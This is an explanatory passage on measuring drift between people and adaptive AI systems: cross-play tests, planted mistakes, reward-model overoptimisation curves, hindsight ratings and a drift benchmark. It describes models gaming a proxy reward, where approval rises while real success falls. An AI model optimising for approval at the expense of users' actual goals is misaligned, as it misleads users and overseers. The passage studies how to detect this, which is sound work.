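Since nobody new played with the last agent, the experiment cannot show whether that agent relied on its users' habits. To find out, researchers have to separate partners that learned together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) did this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with programs that play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints. The researchers trained twelve programs with each method and paired each with the others, a test called *cross-play*.

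| Training method | Score with its usual partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice against itself | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Colours relabelled at random (other-play) | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Extra practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and extra practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good until the programs get new partners. One program hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play discourages such private codes by changing the colour names separately for each player during training. The idea is clearer in a simpler game, where two strangers must pick the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.9. Strangers who both pick among the nine match only one time in nine, so they do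 better to choose the 0.9 lever.

Twenty members of a board game club then played with two of the programs. They averaged 15.75 points with one trained by other-play and 9.15 with a leading program trained by ordinary practice. The second program had scored 20.99 in cross-play with programs that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. Playing well with near-copies is therefore weak evidence that a program will play well with people. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) recommends also testing with partners trained by other methods, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well such methods withstand differences in implementation.

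The same test can be applied to a person and a decoder. In this invented example, the numbers are success rates on assigned commands.

| | Old decoder | New decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Person before practice | 60% | 50% |
| Person after practice | 70% | 85% |

With the old decoder, practice adds 10 points. Without practice, the new decoder takes away 10. If the two effects simply added up, the practised person would get 60% with the new decoder. The actual rate is 85%, and the difference is

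85 − 70 − 50 + 60 = 25 points

These 25 points come from a *shared convention*, habits and settings that work only in combination. They happen to equal the whole gain from 60% to 85% because the other two effects cancel out. With 100 commands per cell, chance would move the 25-point figure by about 9 points either way.

A shared convention can form without drift from intent. In this example the person gets what they want more often than before, as in successful recoding. If the 70, 50 and 85 were instead 45, 35 and 45, the convention would again be worth 45 − 45 − 35 + 60 = 25 points, but success would have fallen from 60% to 45%. If the proxy score rose over the same period, the pair would have drifted. The swap measures how much the person and the AI system depend on each other, but only the change in success shows whether that dependence is good for the person.

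The top row of the table is hard to fill because an engineer can reload an old decoder, but people cannot simply unlearn what they know. Testing the new decoder with an unpractised person therefore requires a newcomer. Newcomers have different muscles and habits, so a decoder fitted to one person's arm might fail on theirs even if that person and the decoder had developed no convention. Testing newcomers on the old decoder as well helps, because a poor fit to their bodies would probably show up there too. The session also has to be short, since people compensate for some changes within tens of attempts. Reloading the old software after finding drift does not restore the original pair, because the person has changed too.

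Researchers who study how programs develop languages also need to check whether the receiver uses the messages, because a code can look shared even when the receiver ignores it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where they change what the receiver does. One measure of signalling, *speaker consistency*, is the mutual information between a program's message and its own next action. In simple games, Lowe and colleagues found programs whose messages predicted their own moves but had no effect on the other player. Ada's broken lamp remote has the same fault, since her button presses follow the lamp's changes but don't cause them. To measure listening, the researchers recommend substituting other messages and recording how the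 receiver's choices change. An engineer could test a robot arm this way by briefly replacing the user's signal with random input. If the arm still goes to the cup, the copilot is choosing the goal.

### Small random changes and planted mistakes

Waggoner proposes adding random changes to the decoder, so that the decoder in use is D + δ, where δ is independent of anything the volunteer does. Without these changes, large errors disappear as the decoder improves, which can make an unchanged volunteer seem to have changed. With them, a mixture of small and large errors would occur both early and late in the experiment, so an engineer could compare the volunteer's response to a 3 cm error in both periods. Waggoner does not test the proposal. The random changes make the decoder slightly worse to use, and smaller changes need more repetitions before their effect can be distinguished from noise.

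Planted mistakes apply the same idea to drift from intent. On a few randomly chosen occasions, Rosa's band would do something other than what it had decoded, and the software would record whether she cancelled. In week 1 she cancels about 91% of wrong commands, and in week 10 about 21%. The software sees that she cancels 8 of every 100 ordinary commands in week 10. If she cancels only wrong ones, the number of wrong commands is

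8 / 0.21 ≈ 38 in every 100

This matches her friend's notes, and nobody had to ask her anything. It still depends on the assumption that she doesn't want the planted actions, which is much safer than assuming she wants everything she fails to cancel.

The estimate requires many planted mistakes. With 50, the plausible range is about 25 to 84 wrong commands per 100. With 500, it narrows to 32 to 46, but at five planted mistakes a day, Rosa's test would take 100 days. A company could instead plant one mistake for each of 500 users, but the average would hide the people who have given up correcting mistakes. The planted mistakes must also resemble real ones. If the band turned off the heating in January, Rosa would notice at once, and the test would wrongly suggest that she still notices every mistake. Users should agree to the test beforehand, and it should not be used on wheelchairs, where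 a planted mistake could injure someone.

### Score and success as training continues

A developer who keeps every version of a system can plot the proxy score and the reference measure against the amount of training and see where they diverge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted such curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the reference measure. They then trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of replies and used these as the proxies.

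They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. The amount of optimisation is d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original replies and its optimised ones. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell:

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

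reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to picking from about 1,400 replies. Picking from 60,000 would take over 40 times the work and lower the gold score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

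Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot be the whole explanation, because such noise only slows the gains, and the gold score fell after its peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. It worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

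*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage where a higher proxy score strictly lowers the true one, which excludes cases where the true score only lags behind the proxy. It also treats the amount of preference data and the distance from the original model as separate budgets, whereas earlier research often took the proxy as given.

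The gold model stands in for people, but unlike them it does not adapt to the assistant. To draw the curve for a real assistant, a developer would give every saved version the same requests with checkable answers, then plot each version's predicted rating and its share of correct replies. Where only people can judge the replies, the raters should not know which version wrote them. Long-time users may have come to prefer the assistant's style, so newcomers should rate the replies too. If only the long-time users prefer the late versions, the curve reflects their adaptation as well as the assistant's.

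### Asking again later

People can judge some replies only after acting on them. A developer can ask users to rate a reply immediately and again a month later, then track the gap between the two ratings across versions of the assistant. For example, the same users might rate replies from two versions.

| Version | Rated good at once | Rated good a month later |
|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 74% |
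| June | 88% | 69% |

Immediate approval has risen by 8 points and later approval has fallen by 5, which is the pattern of drift from intent. The later question should be about facts where possible, such as "Did the total include every row?" rather than "Were you satisfied?", because people tend to defend choices they have made.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on hindsight ratings, which raters give after seeing a simulated outcome of following the advice. They argue that an immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen next, and that the assistant's reply can distort this expectation. In tests with advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, assistants trained this way served users better than assistants trained on immediate ratings. But hindsight ratings depend on how accurate the simulation is, and they too become a proxy score once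 developers train on them. Developers would then need another check that stays out of training.

Later answers also miss consequences that never become visible. A person who took bad investment advice in a good year may be delighted with it. If Bob had been converted to conspiracy theories, he would approve of them however late he was asked, so a test for changed wishes needs a record of what he wanted at the start. People who stopped using the assistant are the hardest to reach and may have the most to complain about.

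### A benchmark for finding where drift began

Many standard drift detectors monitor one model's error rate, which requires a steady supply of correct answers. In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for the harder task of finding which part of a system drifted, who was responsible and when the drift started. They inserted one disturbance into each of 1,918 copies of recorded demonstrations of household tasks. For example, an object moves to another place, the agent misidentifies an object or repeats an action in a loop, a new rule locks the fridge, or a person takes over for three to eight steps.

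The first version of the records included a field that changed only after a disturbance, so a program could find the starting point by reading that field. Zuniga and colleagues removed it and trained several kinds of model on the remaining fields. They scored the models with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and counts every category equally. The models reached about 0.70 for identifying the affected part of the system, 0.85 for who was responsible, and 0.49 for the exact mechanism. Their estimates of the starting point were off by about four steps. Simple models did as well as a more complex one.

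We can learn little about Rosa's band from these results. The human in the recordings follows a script, and neither the human nor the system adapts to the other. The researchers also kept a disturbance only if it visibly changed what happened afterwards, which excludes the least noticeable drift. And the benchmark labels a person's takeover as drift, whereas a real user might take over to correct the system's drift. The giveaway field is still a useful warning for anyone who tests detectors on artificial drift, since a detector may learn to recognize signs of the insertion and fail on drift that occurs naturally.

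### Matching tests to cases

Drift from intent and sensor drift are the easiest of the four cases to confuse in a check session because success falls in both, so the tester also needs the proxy score to tell them apart. A change in what the person wants is the hardest to recognise because most tests use either the person's current wishes or assigned goals. The table gives the expected result of each test when only one of the four cases has occurred.

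| Test | Drift from intent | Sensor drift | Recoding | Changed want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between signal distributions | often no alarm | alarm | alarm, though nothing is lost | alarm if the mix of commands changes |
| CUSUM on cancellations | no alarm | alarm | brief alarm at most | no alarm |
| Check session, goals stated first | success falls | success falls | success dips, then recovers | success holds for today's goals and falls for old ones |
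| Old decoder brought back | old one does better if retraining did the damage | both do badly | old one does worse | old one does worse on today's goals |
| Partners swapped | shared convention may be large or small | little shared convention | large shared convention | little shared convention on assigned goals |
| Planted mistakes | person cancels fewer of them | person cancels most | person cancels most | person cancels most |
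| Score and success plotted together | curves part | both fall | both dip, then recover | curves stay together if the goals are current |
| Asking again later | approval at first, complaints later | complaints both times | approval both times | approval both times |
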